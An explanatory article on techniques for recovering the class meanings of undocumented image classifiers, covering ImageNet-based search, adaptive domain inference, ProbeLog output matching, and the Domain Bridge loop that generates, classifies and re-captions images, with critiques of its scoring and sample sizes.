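# Using generative image models to reveal the fine-grained classes of a target classifier

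## What does it mean to find out which classes a classifier recognises?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". Developers build one by training a neural network on pictures that people have already sorted. The trained network outputs only a class number, such as 0, 1 or 2. The names of the classes are in a separate list, which the developer might not publish. Someone who has the network but not the list can run the network on any picture and still not know what the result means.

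Researchers have tried to recover the missing names of a classifier's classes from how it responds to pictures. One approach is to generate pictures from a written description with an image model, note which ones the classifier assigns to a given class, describe those, and repeat the process with the better description.

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models, holds many networks without such a list. One is *timm-resnet50-beans-copy*, uploaded by the user nateraw. Its documentation is 63 bytes long and consists of two tags and the name of the software library that loads the model. The weights file, which stores what the network learned in training, is 94.4 megabytes and contains more than 23 million numbers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) used this model as a test case in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*.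 All three of its classes responded strongly to photographs of leaves, and the researchers guessed that it might sort leaves similar to those of bean plants. Their search did not use the word "beans" from the model's name.

Classes 0 and 1 are probably plant diseases. The user who uploaded the model also added a collection of bean-leaf photographs to Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Beans* lists three labels: 0 for angular leaf spot, 1 for bean rust and 2 for healthy. The model's name, its three classes and its uploader all suggest that it was trained on this collection. If so, the investigation found the right kind of picture but missed the difference between the classes.

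### Who wants to know

Most models on Hugging Face are poorly documented. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) examined the model cards (the description pages) of 1.2 million models of all kinds. Over 30% of the models had no card, and another 28.9% had a card that was empty or an unfilled template. The researchers could not determine how many of the remaining cards describe the training data. They are interested in the problem for a practical reason, which is that someone who needs a dog recogniser could save the cost of training one if there were a way to find the models that already have a class for dogs.

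Auditors may want to identify a classifier's classes because they distrust its makers. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for text classifiers, which websites use to filter spam or moderate comments, and raises the concern that makers may withhold the meaning of the labels on purpose. *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2024) notes that forensic investigators may find a classifier on a seized device or behind a remote service. Investigators already have techniques for examining a classifier further, such as testing whether a certain photograph was in the training data, but most of these require them to know the data domain, that is, whether the classifier is meant for faces, X-rays or street scenes.

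Developers who have the full list of class names may still doubt that the names match what the classifier recognises. *Domain Bridge* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2024), which set out the generate-and-describe approach, examined a classifier for 40 facial attributes. The classifier consistently assigned pictures generated from the description "man, tie and shirt" to the class "no beard". The researchers suspect that it relies partly on clothing. A more mundane explanation may be that the generator mostly draws clean-shaven men when the description mentions a tie, but a developer would want to investigate in either case.

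### Outputs and access

For a picture x, a classifier M with n classes computes n numbers, M₁(x) to Mₙ(x). The last step usually scales them so that none is negative and they add up to 1, and people then read them as probabilities. With four classes, the result might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. A hard label keeps only the position of the largest number, here the third class.

Losing the probabilities makes an investigator's search harder. Suppose a new picture raises the probability of the class under study from 0.05 to 0.30 while another class stays ahead. An investigator who sees the probabilities knows that the new picture is closer, but one who sees only hard labels can't detect any progress until a picture makes that class the top prediction. *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack* (2023), a related method for identifying training data, assumes that the classifier returns its probabilities. The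 methods of Zhang and his co-authors need only hard labels, so they also work on classifiers that don't return probabilities.

An investigator with black-box access to a model can only submit images and read the outputs. An internet service is a black box, and so is a chip that hides its internals. An investigator with white-box access can also read the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how sensitive each output is to a small change in each pixel.

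Anyone can download the bean model, so it is open to white-box inspection, but none of its 23 million numbers has a label such as "rust". Zhang and colleagues argue that a poorly documented weights file reveals so little that black-box methods are worth using on it too. Gradients do make the search somewhat easier, but the investigator still has to work out what the results mean.

### Three tools

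**CLIP.** *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced a pair of networks that place pictures and texts in a common space. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a text encoder does the same for a phrase. The researchers trained both encoders on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch has more than a billion possible pairings of a picture with a text, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training raises the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lowers that of all the others. (Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) A photograph of a parrot therefore lies near the words "parrot on a branch" and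 far from "chest X-ray". An ordinary classifier chooses among classes that its developer fixed in advance, whereas CLIP can score a picture against any phrase, although it cannot write the phrases itself and someone has to supply them.

**Stable Diffusion** draws a picture from a description. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues presented in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). During training, the developers compress a picture into a smaller array of numbers, add random noise to it, and train a network to estimate that noise by minimising the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes how the program then generates a picture: it starts from an array of pure noise, removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, and expands the cleaned array into a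 full picture. A text encoder such as CLIP's turns the description into embeddings, which the denoising network combines with the partly denoised array at every step through cross-attention. The starting noise depends on a random seed, so a user can get as many different pictures as needed from one description, such as "a car on a road", by changing the seed. An investigator can therefore test a description statistically by counting how many of its pictures the classifier assigns to a given class.

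A **captioner** is a model that turns a picture into words. The most relevant one here is *BLIP* (2022). Its image encoder divides the picture into patches and encodes them as a sequence, as the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. A text decoder then writes a matching sentence. BLIP's developers trained it on pictures and texts from the web, after adding machine-written captions and removing captions that were too noisy. *Domain Bridge* uses BLIP as part of a program called CLIP Interrogator, which follows BLIP's sentence with a string of keywords that score well under CLIP. *Reading Is Believing* (2024), a comparison of captioners, questions whether CLIP Interrogator counts as one, because it writes prompts for image generators rather than text for people. For example, the keywords in *Domain Bridge* for one generated picture of an old car include "rubber hose", "race style"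 and "mr bean".

Zhang and colleagues call the generator the decoder, because it turns an embedding into pictures, and they call the path from pictures back to words the encoder. All of these components were ready-made. The investigator learns about the target classifier only from the labels it returns.

### Two meanings of "finer class"

*Domain Bridge* promises to find "finer-grained" classes, and the phrase can refer to two different things.

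An output class may be narrower than the investigator's first guess. For example, an investigator might see that a class responds to portraits and name it "face", when the developer trained it on faces with glasses. The classifier already has a separate output for this class, so the task is to find a sufficiently exact name. In the bean model, "leaf" is not exact enough because it describes all three classes.

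An output class may also contain a subgroup of pictures that the classifier treats differently from the rest. Suppose a class is correctly known to be "bee", but nearly all the bees in the training data sat on flowers. The classifier may do well on bees on flowers and often fail on bees on bare concrete. It has no separate output for "bee on concrete", so the investigator has to propose that subgroup, obtain pictures of it, and compare the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on other bees.

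Black-box work on undocumented models mainly tries to identify output classes, the narrower sense of "class". Subgroups are studied mostly by researchers looking for errors in classifiers whose labels they know, since they need the labels to say what counts as an error. The "no beard" result doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a search for the name of a class produced a description that may point to a fault.

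### Why the labels do not settle the question

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so it assigns a class to every picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that detects glasses on human faces and could also label a picture of a cat "glasses". Class probabilities don't solve this problem, because they have to add up to 1 even when no class fits.

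The cat is only their illustration, but the 2023 study of undocumented models measured the same effect. Zhang and colleagues gave a classifier for ten everyday kinds of object and animal pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It classified 94% of the airliners as "airplane", along with 74% of the hammerhead sharks and 60% of the mountains.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 7,000 digits. A classifier with three classes divides all of these pictures among the three, so at least one class must contain a third or more of them. That class includes the few thousand pictures the developer had in mind, but nearly all of its pictures look like static.

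For this reason Zhang and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single solution. More queries would not remove the difficulty, because an investigator who knew the label of every possible picture would still have to decide which of the pictures in class 1 the class is about. That decision also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A forensic investigator who wants to know what the glasses detector is for should report human faces, while a developer who worries about stray inputs may be more interested in the cats.

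Investigators get to an answer by adding requirements. Zhang and his co-authors have phrased them in slightly different ways over the years, but they come down to these:

- The pictures have to produce the right response. *Domain Bridge* calls this relevance: the share of the pictures generated from a description that the classifier puts in the class under study.
- They have to be varied. Photographs of one person would satisfy a face class perfectly, yet "human faces" is a much more probable purpose than "faces of person A". The name for this in *Domain Bridge* is generality.
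- They have to form a meaningful category. Airliners, warplanes, wings and sharks may all land in one class, and common sense removes the sharks and calls the remainder "aircraft".

Making a description more general tends to make it less relevant, because a broader description covers more pictures outside the class. Du and colleagues arrived at nearly the same two properties for text, which they called "precise" and "general".

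The requirement that a class be meaningful is different in kind because it assumes that developers train classifiers on things that have names. That assumption is reasonable, but a developer who wants to hide a model's purpose can exploit it. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training a classifier on 60,000 handwritten digits and adding 500 pictures of an unrelated object for each digit, such as aeroplanes for the digit 0. The classifier still reached 99.2% accuracy. When they searched ImageNet for the meaning of the class for 0, they got "wing, airliner, warplane and airship". This category was varied and sensible, and the classifier gave the right response to it about three-quarters of the time, but it had nothing to do with the model's purpose.

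The methods take meaning from different sources. The 2023 study takes it from the tree of categories into which ImageNet's makers sorted their pictures. *Domain Bridge* takes it from language, by considering only embeddings that correspond to a written description. Zhang and colleagues concede that this may miss visual subtleties that are hard to put into words.

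## How far can a fixed collection of labelled images go?

The simplest way to find out what a class means is to show the classifier pictures that people have already labelled. If the classifier assigns nearly all photographs of airliners to class 0, that class probably has something to do with aircraft. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a systematic search using ImageNet, which arranges its 1,000 classes as a tree. Narrow categories such as "airliner" are the leaves, and each higher node is the union of the nodes below it.

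### Scoring the candidates

The search gives every candidate meaning two scores. One, the functional score, is the share of a group of pictures that the classifier puts in the class under study. To calculate it, the investigator takes the pictures of one ImageNet class, makes altered copies by adding a little noise and by shifting, rotating and tilting them, and submits them all to the classifier. The copies are included because a useful classifier should give the same result when a picture moves slightly, and the researchers expect a classifier to lose this stability on kinds of pictures it never saw in training.

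One pass through the collection produces a score for every output class. With 50 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, the pass takes 50,000 queries, plus one for each altered copy.

The semantic score measures how closely related the selected ImageNet classes are by averaging the closeness of every pair. The closeness of two classes is 1 divided by the number of steps on the shortest path between them in the tree. Two leaves with the same parent are two steps apart, so their closeness is 0.5.

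The search looks for the selection with the highest weighted sum:

α × functional score + (1 − α) × semantic score

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The number of possible selections from 1,000 classes has more than 300 digits, so nobody can check them all. The researchers use a shortcut instead:

1. Compute the functional score of every ImageNet class and keep those above a threshold.
2. Compute the tree distances between the classes that remain.
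3. Group these classes with K-medoids, an algorithm that picks some of them as centres and assigns each of the others to the nearest centre. Merge any clusters whose centres are very close together.
4. Choose the cluster with the highest functional score.
5. Within that cluster, keep only the individual pictures that the classifier assigns to the class under study.

### Why the shark drops out

Zhang and colleagues tried this on the classifier that mistook sharks for aeroplanes. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For the class "airplane", the four highest functional scores were for airliner (0.94), wing (0.92), warplane (0.84) and hammerhead shark (0.74).

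These scores alone give little reason to exclude the shark, since adding it to the three aircraft classes lowers their average only from 0.90 to 0.86. The tree gives a much stronger reason. Suppose, for simplicity, that the three aircraft classes are each two steps apart and the shark is ten steps from all of them. The aircraft then have a semantic score of 0.5. With the shark included, three pairs have a closeness of 0.5 and three have a closeness of 0.1, so the score falls to 0.3. If α is 0.5, the weighted sum drops from 0.70 to 0.58. In the actual search, the final selection for "airplane" was airliner, wing and warplane, with a functional score of 0.90.

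The researchers wanted the semantic score to favour general categories as well as meaningful ones, but an average of closeness can't favour general ones, because adding a more distant relative lowers it and adding an equally close one leaves it unchanged. The merging distance in step 3 controls breadth. A large value produces a general category and a small one a more specific subclass. The researchers advise trying several values until the result looks reasonable, which is awkward when the investigator doesn't know the right level of detail.

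### How well the search did

In a controlled test, the researchers trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and then ranked all 1,000 by functional score alone. The classifier was 77% accurate. The correct class came first for six of the ten. For the other four, a relative or lookalike came first:

- Eskimo dog for Siberian husky
- clumber spaniel for English setter
- tabby cat for Egyptian cat
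- dugong, a sea cow, for grey whale

The dugong scored 0.94 for the grey whale class and the tiger shark came second with 0.90, so real grey whales can't have scored more than 0.90. The classifier had only ten classes, and probably none of the others was a better match for a large grey animal in water.

Several of the second-best matches are plainly not close to their target classes, although Zhang and colleagues describe the second-best matches as very close too. The second-best match for the kit fox was an orchid (0.70), for the lesser panda a ladybug (0.54), and for the Persian cat a mosquito net (0.48). The scores are also fairly rough because, with 50 pictures per class, a single picture changes a score by 0.02, which is the difference between the scores for "airliner" and "wing".

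On the CIFAR-10 classifier, nine of the ten best matches were sensible, such as schooner for "ship" and bullfrog for "frog". The exception was "truck", whose best match was "entertainment center" (a television cabinet), with a score of 0.96. The researchers attribute this to their shared rectangular shape. No other match in this test scored higher, so a high score does not rule out this kind of mistake. The tree probably helps, since a copy of the classifier trained on pictures selected with both scores recognised 79.8% of trucks, compared with 38.7% when the pictures were selected with the functional score alone.

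The full search is hard to grade because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 use different words for the same things. The researchers compared the labels with word2vec, a program that turns words into embeddings. For "cat", the search returned five kinds of domestic cat, with a perfect similarity of 1.00 because the word "cat" appears in the labels. For "automobile", it returned convertible, sports car, minivan and station wagon, with a similarity of only 0.39, although most people would call that result correct.

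The most convincing result comes from an undocumented 1,000-class model that the researchers picked at random from Hugging Face, a MobileNet (a type of small, efficient network). For 991 of the classes, the search settled on a single ImageNet leaf, with an average functional score of 0.77. The model's outputs were also in the same order as ImageNet's classes. Used as an ImageNet classifier, the model correctly labelled 69.5% of ImageNet's test pictures and 99.5% of its training pictures. Networks usually do better on pictures they have already seen, so this gap is strong evidence that the model was trained on ImageNet. This model is also the easiest possible case for the search, because the investigator's collection and the training data were the same.

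### Missing classes and missing detail

The search can only return what is in the collection. ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include deer, so for CIFAR-10's "deer" class the search returned hartebeest, impala and gazelle, which are all antelopes. An investigator who didn't know the class's name would have reported "antelope" and had no reason to doubt it.

The collection also limits how specific the results can be. For all three classes of the bean-leaf model, the best match in ImageNet was "plant". More queries would not have helped, because ImageNet had no separate classes for healthy and diseased leaves.

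The search is supposed to return "not found" when nothing in the collection is similar enough. This only works if unrelated pictures get low scores, and the shark and the television cabinet show that they sometimes don't.

A larger collection would reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues mention Google's JFT-3B, which has a hierarchy of about 30,000 labels, and a medical counterpart of ImageNet at Stanford, but neither was public when they wrote. Investigators can also add their own pictures to the tree. With either option, testing every class takes more queries, and the owner of a remote service may notice tens of thousands of unusual requests.

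### Searching adaptively

*Adaptive domain inference* reduces the number of queries by concentrating on promising classes as the search proceeds. *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack* presents the method from the point of view of an attacker who wants to learn enough about a model's training data to reconstruct some of it. The model runs as an online service, and its owner has removed every description from it. The attacker knows the input image size and the number of classes, and receives the probability of each class. For services that return only hard labels, the paper proposes building substitute probabilities with an existing technique, but its experiments use the model's real probabilities.

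The attacker gathers as many labelled collections as possible and arranges them in a tree. In the experiments, each collection was a branch and each of its classes a leaf. Every branch and leaf has a probability, and at the start all those under the same parent are equally likely. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Walk from the root to a leaf, choosing at random according to the probabilities, and draw a picture from that leaf.
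2. Submit the picture and measure how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes.
3. If one or a few classes stand out, raise the probability of the leaf and lower that of its siblings. If the probabilities are nearly even, do the opposite. Then make a smaller change of the same kind to the branch above.

The measure in step 2 is normalised entropy. For m classes with probabilities v₁ to vₘ, it is

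H = −(1 / log₂ m) × Σ vᵢ log₂ vᵢ

The normalised entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes have equal shares. The attack counts a picture as recognised if H is at most 0.83, a threshold the researchers found by experiment. This test is lenient. With ten classes, a picture passes even if the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.45 and splits the rest equally among the other nine, because its entropy is about 0.82.

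Each change equals the node's level in the tree (1 for the root, 3 for a leaf in the experiments) divided by the total number of nodes. With about 60 leaves under seven collections, one recognised picture adds roughly 0.04 to the probability of its leaf, which starts at about 0.12 on average. Changes ten times larger made the search swing back and forth without settling, and changes ten times smaller made it very slow. The researchers also added a correction: when a leaf becomes more likely than all its siblings together, the excess passes to the siblings. Without this correction, the search tended to get stuck in whichever branch it favoured early on.

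The search stops when the average entropy of a batch of 1,000 pictures falls to 0.83 or below. In the experiments, this took about 40 batches, or 40,000 queries. An attacker who tries 100 batches without reaching that threshold can conclude that the tree probably contains none of the classifier's classes.

The researchers tested the adaptive attack on five classifiers. They trained each on ten classes drawn at random from a pool of seventy, which included handwritten characters, faces, clothing and everyday objects. They then removed those ten from the attacker's tree, so the attack could only find similar classes. They compared it with an earlier method, *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack*, which trains an image generator on each candidate collection while the target classifier influences the training, and ranks the collections by how little the classifier distorts the result. The adaptive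 attack needed about a hundredth as many queries. The pictures it selected were also more similar to the real training data and worked about 20% better for helping to reconstruct training pictures. The published version by Gu, He and Chen (2025), *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*, adds a simpler attack based on hypothesis testing to the comparison. The adaptive attack still converged fastest and used the fewest queries.

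The method measures whether the classifier is confident, but not which class it is confident about. It produces a list of likely subjects for the whole model, such as shirts, digits and faces, and an investigator who wants to name the classes still has to match these subjects to the outputs. The method also assumes that a classifier spreads its probabilities across classes when a picture is unfamiliar, so if a classifier confidently labels sharks as aeroplanes, the list will wrongly include sharks.

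The attack depends on its collection as much as the 2023 search does. The researchers showed this while looking for a defence, when they trained classifiers on pictures scrambled with a secret encoding so that nothing in the attacker's collection resembled the training data. The attack became much less effective, though the classifiers lost up to 7% of their accuracy.

### Matching outputs to text

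ProbeLog, a method by Kahana and colleagues, does not need labels for its pictures. It shows every classifier the same few thousand pictures, called probes, in the same order, and records the list of values that each output produces. Two outputs that respond to dogs should have similar lists, even if they belong to models with different numbers of classes.

CLIP can produce the same kind of list for a written description. It computes how well the word "dog", for example, matches each probe, and these numbers take the place of a classifier's responses. To make the two kinds of list comparable, ProbeLog subtracts the average from each list and divides by the standard deviation. It then measures the distance between them using only the probes with the highest values in the user's query list. The researchers argue that a classifier's weaker responses are mostly noise, and their results support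 this. When they searched by text among classifiers trained on ImageNet classes, the right concept came first 43.8% of the time with the highest-valued probes and 16.9% with all probes. Without the rescaling, the search failed completely.

ProbeLog needs the numerical value of each output, so hard labels are not enough. But the investigator only has to run the model, without computing gradients.

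One test collection has 1,500 models that the researchers trained on subsets of ImageNet, with more than 85,000 outputs in total. The other has 71 real models from Hugging Face, with 400 outputs. The 43.8% success rate is less relevant to an investigator than it looks, because it is for finding a model that recognises a given concept, such as dogs, while an investigator starts with an output and wants the word for it. Each concept also has about 85 correct outputs in the larger collection, and the search succeeds if any one of them comes first.

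Another test is closer to that situation. It matched outputs from the Hugging Face models to the most similar outputs from the 1,500 models, whose classes were known. The best match was correct 40.6% of the time, and the best five included a correct match 58.6% of the time. An investigator with a large library of labelled classifiers could name a fair share of unknown outputs after only 4,000 queries per model, as long as the library covers the right subject.

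The choice of probes affects the results considerably. Kahana and colleagues compared photographs from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), photographs from ImageNet, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, and "dead leaves" (crude artificial patterns). The table gives the percentage of searches in which the first result was correct.

| Probes | Hugging Face output → ImageNet models | Text → Hugging Face models | Text → ImageNet models |
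|---|---|---|---|
| Dead leaves | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| COCO | 40.6 | 34.0 | 43.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | 51.4 | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.8 | 33.1 | 55.4 |

The generated pictures did better than the COCO photographs in all three tests, probably because their prompts were the names of ImageNet objects, so each picture showed one object instead of a whole scene. On real models searched by text, they even did slightly better than ImageNet photographs.

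Probes do not have to show the concept itself, since a picture of a wolf can give some information about an output for dogs. ProbeLog therefore depends less on its collection than a search that can only return the collection's labels, and the user can search for any phrase that CLIP can process. The collection still limits how finely ProbeLog can distinguish concepts. If no probe shows a diseased leaf, the responses are unlikely to separate an output for bean rust from one for another leaf disease. The researchers acknowledge that COCO has no medical pictures and that a search for medical concepts would probably need different probes.

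Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2026) have since published a revised version, *Zero-Shot Model Search via Text-to-Logit Matching*. It corrects for "hubbing", where a few outputs appear among the closest matches for many unrelated words. The correction adjusts each output's distance according to its distances from related concepts. They also found that models near the top of the results tend to be more accurate. This helps someone choosing a dog recogniser, but it suggests that the outputs of poor classifiers are harder to identify.

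### Filling the gaps with generated pictures

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed using generated images to get around the limits of ImageNet. ImageNet has no X-rays, so they generated some with Stable Diffusion. An investigator could add these to the tree as a new branch. They also generated maples with blue and white leaves, which no collection of photographs would contain. Some of the images had errors, but the researchers considered most of them good enough for the search.

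They made these additions by hand and suggested automating the process with a program that generates test images as needed, starting from a prompt for a general concept and narrowing it step by step to a specific object. The investigator would not have to guess in advance which branches the tree should have. They also noted that a generator, unlike ImageNet with its natural images of meaningful things, can produce noise and artefacts that the classifier happens to assign to the right class, so the program would need an additional constraint to keep its results meaningful.

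## How does the loop of generating, classifying and re-describing work?

Zhang, Fang and Chang built the program they had suggested and published it in February 2024 as *Domain Bridge*. The investigator starts with a broad description such as "bird", or with ImageNet's 1,000 class names if there is no better guess. The captions of the generated images that the classifier assigns to the class under study become the next descriptions to try. The search runs separately for each class and produces a short text.

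### What counts as a good description

To compare descriptions, Zhang and colleagues give each one a value. For an embedding e and a class i, it is

V(e) = Pr[argmax M(Dec(e; s)) = i] − λ · E[cos(Enc(Dec(e; s)), e)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- e is the embedding of the description, and s is a random seed.
- Dec(e; s) is the picture that the decoder draws from e with the seed s.
- M is the target classifier, and argmax M(x) is its hard label for a picture x.
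- Pr[…] is the probability, over all seeds, that the picture lands in class i. This is the relevance of the description.
- Enc(x) is the embedding that CLIP's image encoder computes for a picture x.
- E[cos(…)] is the average cosine similarity, over all seeds, between the pictures and the description.
- λ is a fixed number that sets how much the cosine counts.

The researchers subtract the cosine to reward variety, even though a high cosine means that the pictures match the description well. They reason that a general description leaves a lot open. The word "bird" can produce a sparrow, an eagle or a penguin, each with many features that the word doesn't mention, so the embeddings of these pictures scatter and none lies very close to that of "bird". A detailed description leaves less for the seed to determine, so its pictures resemble one another and the text more closely, and the cosine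 is higher.

According to the slides by Zhang and colleagues for a later version of the method, Stable Diffusion reads an embedding of 77 by 768 numbers, with one row for each word or piece of a word. CLIP's embedding of a picture is a single row of 768 numbers. To compute the cosine in the formula, an investigator therefore has to use the single-row summary that CLIP also produces for a text.

### A worked example

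Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with a class that, unknown to the investigator, means "parrot". They give no scores, so the numbers in this table are invented.

| Description | Relevance | Average cosine | V with λ = 0 | V with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| green parrot on a branch | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| parrot | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

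With λ = 0, only relevance counts, and "green parrot on a branch" scores highest even though the class has nothing to do with green feathers or branches. With λ = 1, "parrot" scores highest because its pictures vary more. "Bird" is the most general description, but the classifier assigns four out of five of its pictures to other classes.

In this example, "parrot" ranks first for any λ between about 0.3 and 14.6. The over-specific description ranks first below that range, and "bird" ranks first above it. An investigator would not know the range in advance, and Zhang and colleagues do not report which λ they used.

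The cosines in the table are close together because CLIP cosines usually are. Even a well-matched picture and text often have a cosine of only about 0.3. With λ = 1, the cosine can therefore determine which of two descriptions scores higher when their relevance is nearly equal, but it rarely outweighs a large difference in relevance.

### The five components

The search moves back and forth between pictures and text, using five components:

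- The description decoder, which consists of CLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion 1.5, turns a text into a picture.
- The image encoder, CLIP Interrogator, turns a picture back into a text.
- The description enricher adds details to a broad description, such as a subclass, a colour, a shape or a pose.
- The description summariser shortens a long description.
- The description grouper merges several similar descriptions into one.

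GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, does the enriching, summarising and grouping.

Captioning tends to make descriptions more specific, because each caption describes one picture. If the parrot in that picture happens to sit on a branch, the branch goes into the next description, and every parrot in the next batch may sit on one too. The enricher also adds detail, while the summariser and the grouper remove details that the class may not need.

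### The search, step by step

The search builds a tree of descriptions, with the broadest at the root. It works through the tree level by level.

1. Put the starting description at the root.
2. For each description at the end of a branch, draw m pictures.
3. Submit the pictures to the target classifier. If k of them land in the class under study, record a relevance of k/m.
4. If no picture landed in the class and the description is near the top of the tree, go to step 5. Otherwise go to step 6.
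5. Ask the enricher for more detailed versions. Add those that produce at least one hit as children, and repeat from step 2 for each child.
6. Compare the description's relevance with its parent's. If it isn't higher, stop exploring this branch. The root has no parent and skips this test.
7. Caption the k pictures that landed in the class.
8. If a caption is too long, ask the summariser for several shorter versions. Measure the relevance of all versions, including the original, and keep the highest.
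9. If there are so many captions that the tree is growing too fast, ask the grouper to merge similar ones.
10. Add the resulting descriptions as children, and repeat from step 2 for each.
11. Stop when the tree reaches its maximum depth or relevance no longer improves.

The program then computes V for every description in the tree and chooses the one with the highest value. If several descriptions tie, the grouper picks the most representative. The summariser then shortens the chosen description again, as in step 8.

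Suppose the investigator draws 100 pictures of a "bird", and the classifier assigns 20 of them, all showing parrots, to the parrot class. Their captions might include "green parrot", "parrot on branch" and "flying parrot", which the grouper could merge into "parrot". The next 100 pictures would show various kinds of parrot, and the classifier would assign most of them to the class. If the generator kept drawing the wrong kind of parrot, the enricher could suggest "parrot, tropical".

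Real captions are much messier. Zhang and colleagues show some from a search for the "automobile" class of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The last round had about 200 pictures, all of which the classifier labelled as automobiles. One caption described an old car with a surfboard on top, followed by artists' names, "beaver" and "left hand drive". Another included "milk duds", a brand of sweets. GPT-4 summarised all the captions as "car".

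The classifier assigned these pictures to the class, but the description of what they had in common came from GPT-4. Many of the captions also mentioned roads or parking lots, so another language model might have returned "parked car".

### Choosing a starting point

The search takes fewer rounds when it starts from a good first guess. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, once from the single word "place" and once from all of ImageNet's class names. Both runs produced the same answers, but the run from "place" took at most two rounds, while the run from the ImageNet names took up to eight.

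The researchers call the search self-correcting. A wrong description disappears within a round or two because the classifier doesn't assign its pictures to the target class, while a successful one produces many captions, which lead to more pictures of that class. One lucky description among 1,000 can therefore be enough to find the class.

The same mechanism can trap the search. If the first hits all come from one corner of a broad class, their captions will describe that corner and later pictures will stay in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may get stuck this way when it starts from a general description and has a large space to search. The enricher is meant to help by suggesting new directions, but it takes more computing and slows the search. It also runs only when a description gets no hits, so it doesn't help a branch that is getting hits in the wrong corner.

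### General pictures first, specific ones later

Stable Diffusion has a setting called CLIP skip, which changes how closely the pictures follow the text. In version 1.5, the CLIP text encoder processes a description in 12 layers. Stable Diffusion normally uses the output of the last layer, but with a higher CLIP skip it uses the output of an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues explain that earlier layers produce more general pictures and later layers more specific ones. They use a high CLIP skip in the first rounds to vary the search, then lower it to find the exact class.

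*Diffusion Lens* (2024) supports part of this explanation. It generated pictures from the output of different layers of a text encoder, and pictures from later layers showed the relationships in a description more accurately. Stopping the encoder early for "a parrot on a branch" may produce a picture that contains both things without putting the parrot on the branch. Some of the extra variety in the early rounds may therefore come from errors in the pictures.

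Changing CLIP skip also makes relevance harder to compare between rounds. Step 6 compares a description with its parent, but if the search has lowered CLIP skip since the parent was tested, the parent's pictures followed their text less closely. The newer description may score higher for that reason, even if its wording is no better. An investigator could avoid this by regenerating the parent's pictures with the new setting before comparing the two.

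### Relevance is a one-way test

Suppose a class means "dog". The classifier would assign every picture of a golden retriever to it, so "golden retriever" would have a relevance of 1. That score would be correct, but the description would leave out every other breed.

Relevance measures how much of the description lies inside the class, not how much of the class the description covers. To measure coverage directly, the investigator would need a fair sample of the pictures the class is about, and with that sample they wouldn't need the search.

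The cosine term is meant to correct this by favouring "dog" over "golden retriever", but it is only applied at the end, and steps 6 and 8 of the search select by relevance alone. In the parrot example, if the summariser had shortened "green parrot on a branch" to "parrot", step 8 would have rejected the shorter description because its relevance of 0.93 is less than 0.95. The shorter description could still enter the tree through the grouper.

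Over-specific results occur in practice. For CIFAR-10's "bird" and "deer" classes, Zhang and colleagues got "bird sitting on a branch" and "deer standing in a field". They comment that a person can shorten these to "bird" and "deer". That is easy when the class names are known, but an investigator with an undocumented model can't be sure that the branch is irrelevant. Generating birds in flight and birds on water is a better way to check. If the classifier puts these in the same class, the description doesn't need to mention the branch.

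High relevance is also weaker evidence when the classifier has few classes. The classifier assigns every picture to one class, so a description's relevance scores for all the classes add up to 1. If there are only two classes, even an unrelated description like "teapot" has a relevance of at least 0.5 for one of them. A relevance of 0.9 is much less likely to occur by chance when there are 1,000 classes.

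The cosine term also has a weakness, because it falls whenever the pictures don't match the description, whatever the reason. Suppose the generator can't interpret an unusual word and draws nearly identical cars instead. The cosine between the pictures and the word is low, so the formula treats the word as general even though the pictures barely vary. If the class under study is "automobile", this meaningless word gets a high value for both relevance and generality.

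### How many pictures are enough?

The investigator can't know a description's true relevance and has to estimate it from m pictures. If the true relevance is p, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is

√(p(1 − p) / m)

For a true relevance of 0.9 and 20 pictures, the standard error is about 0.07. An estimate of 0.85 or 0.95 would therefore be normal, and the gap between "parrot" and "green parrot on a branch" in the example was only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many pictures they drew for each description.

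Errors of this size matter in step 6, where a description has to beat its parent. Suppose the parent's true relevance is 0.90 and the investigator draws 20 pictures for each:

- A child with a true relevance of 0.95 fails the test about 39% of the time.
- A child with the same relevance as its parent fails about 61% of the time, because ties count against it.
- A child with a true relevance of only 0.85 still passes about 23% of the time.

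The program still computes V for a failed child at the end, as it does for every description in the tree. But the search never captions the failed child's pictures, so it can't find the better descriptions they might have led to. To make the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 twice its standard error, the investigator would need about 220 pictures for each description.

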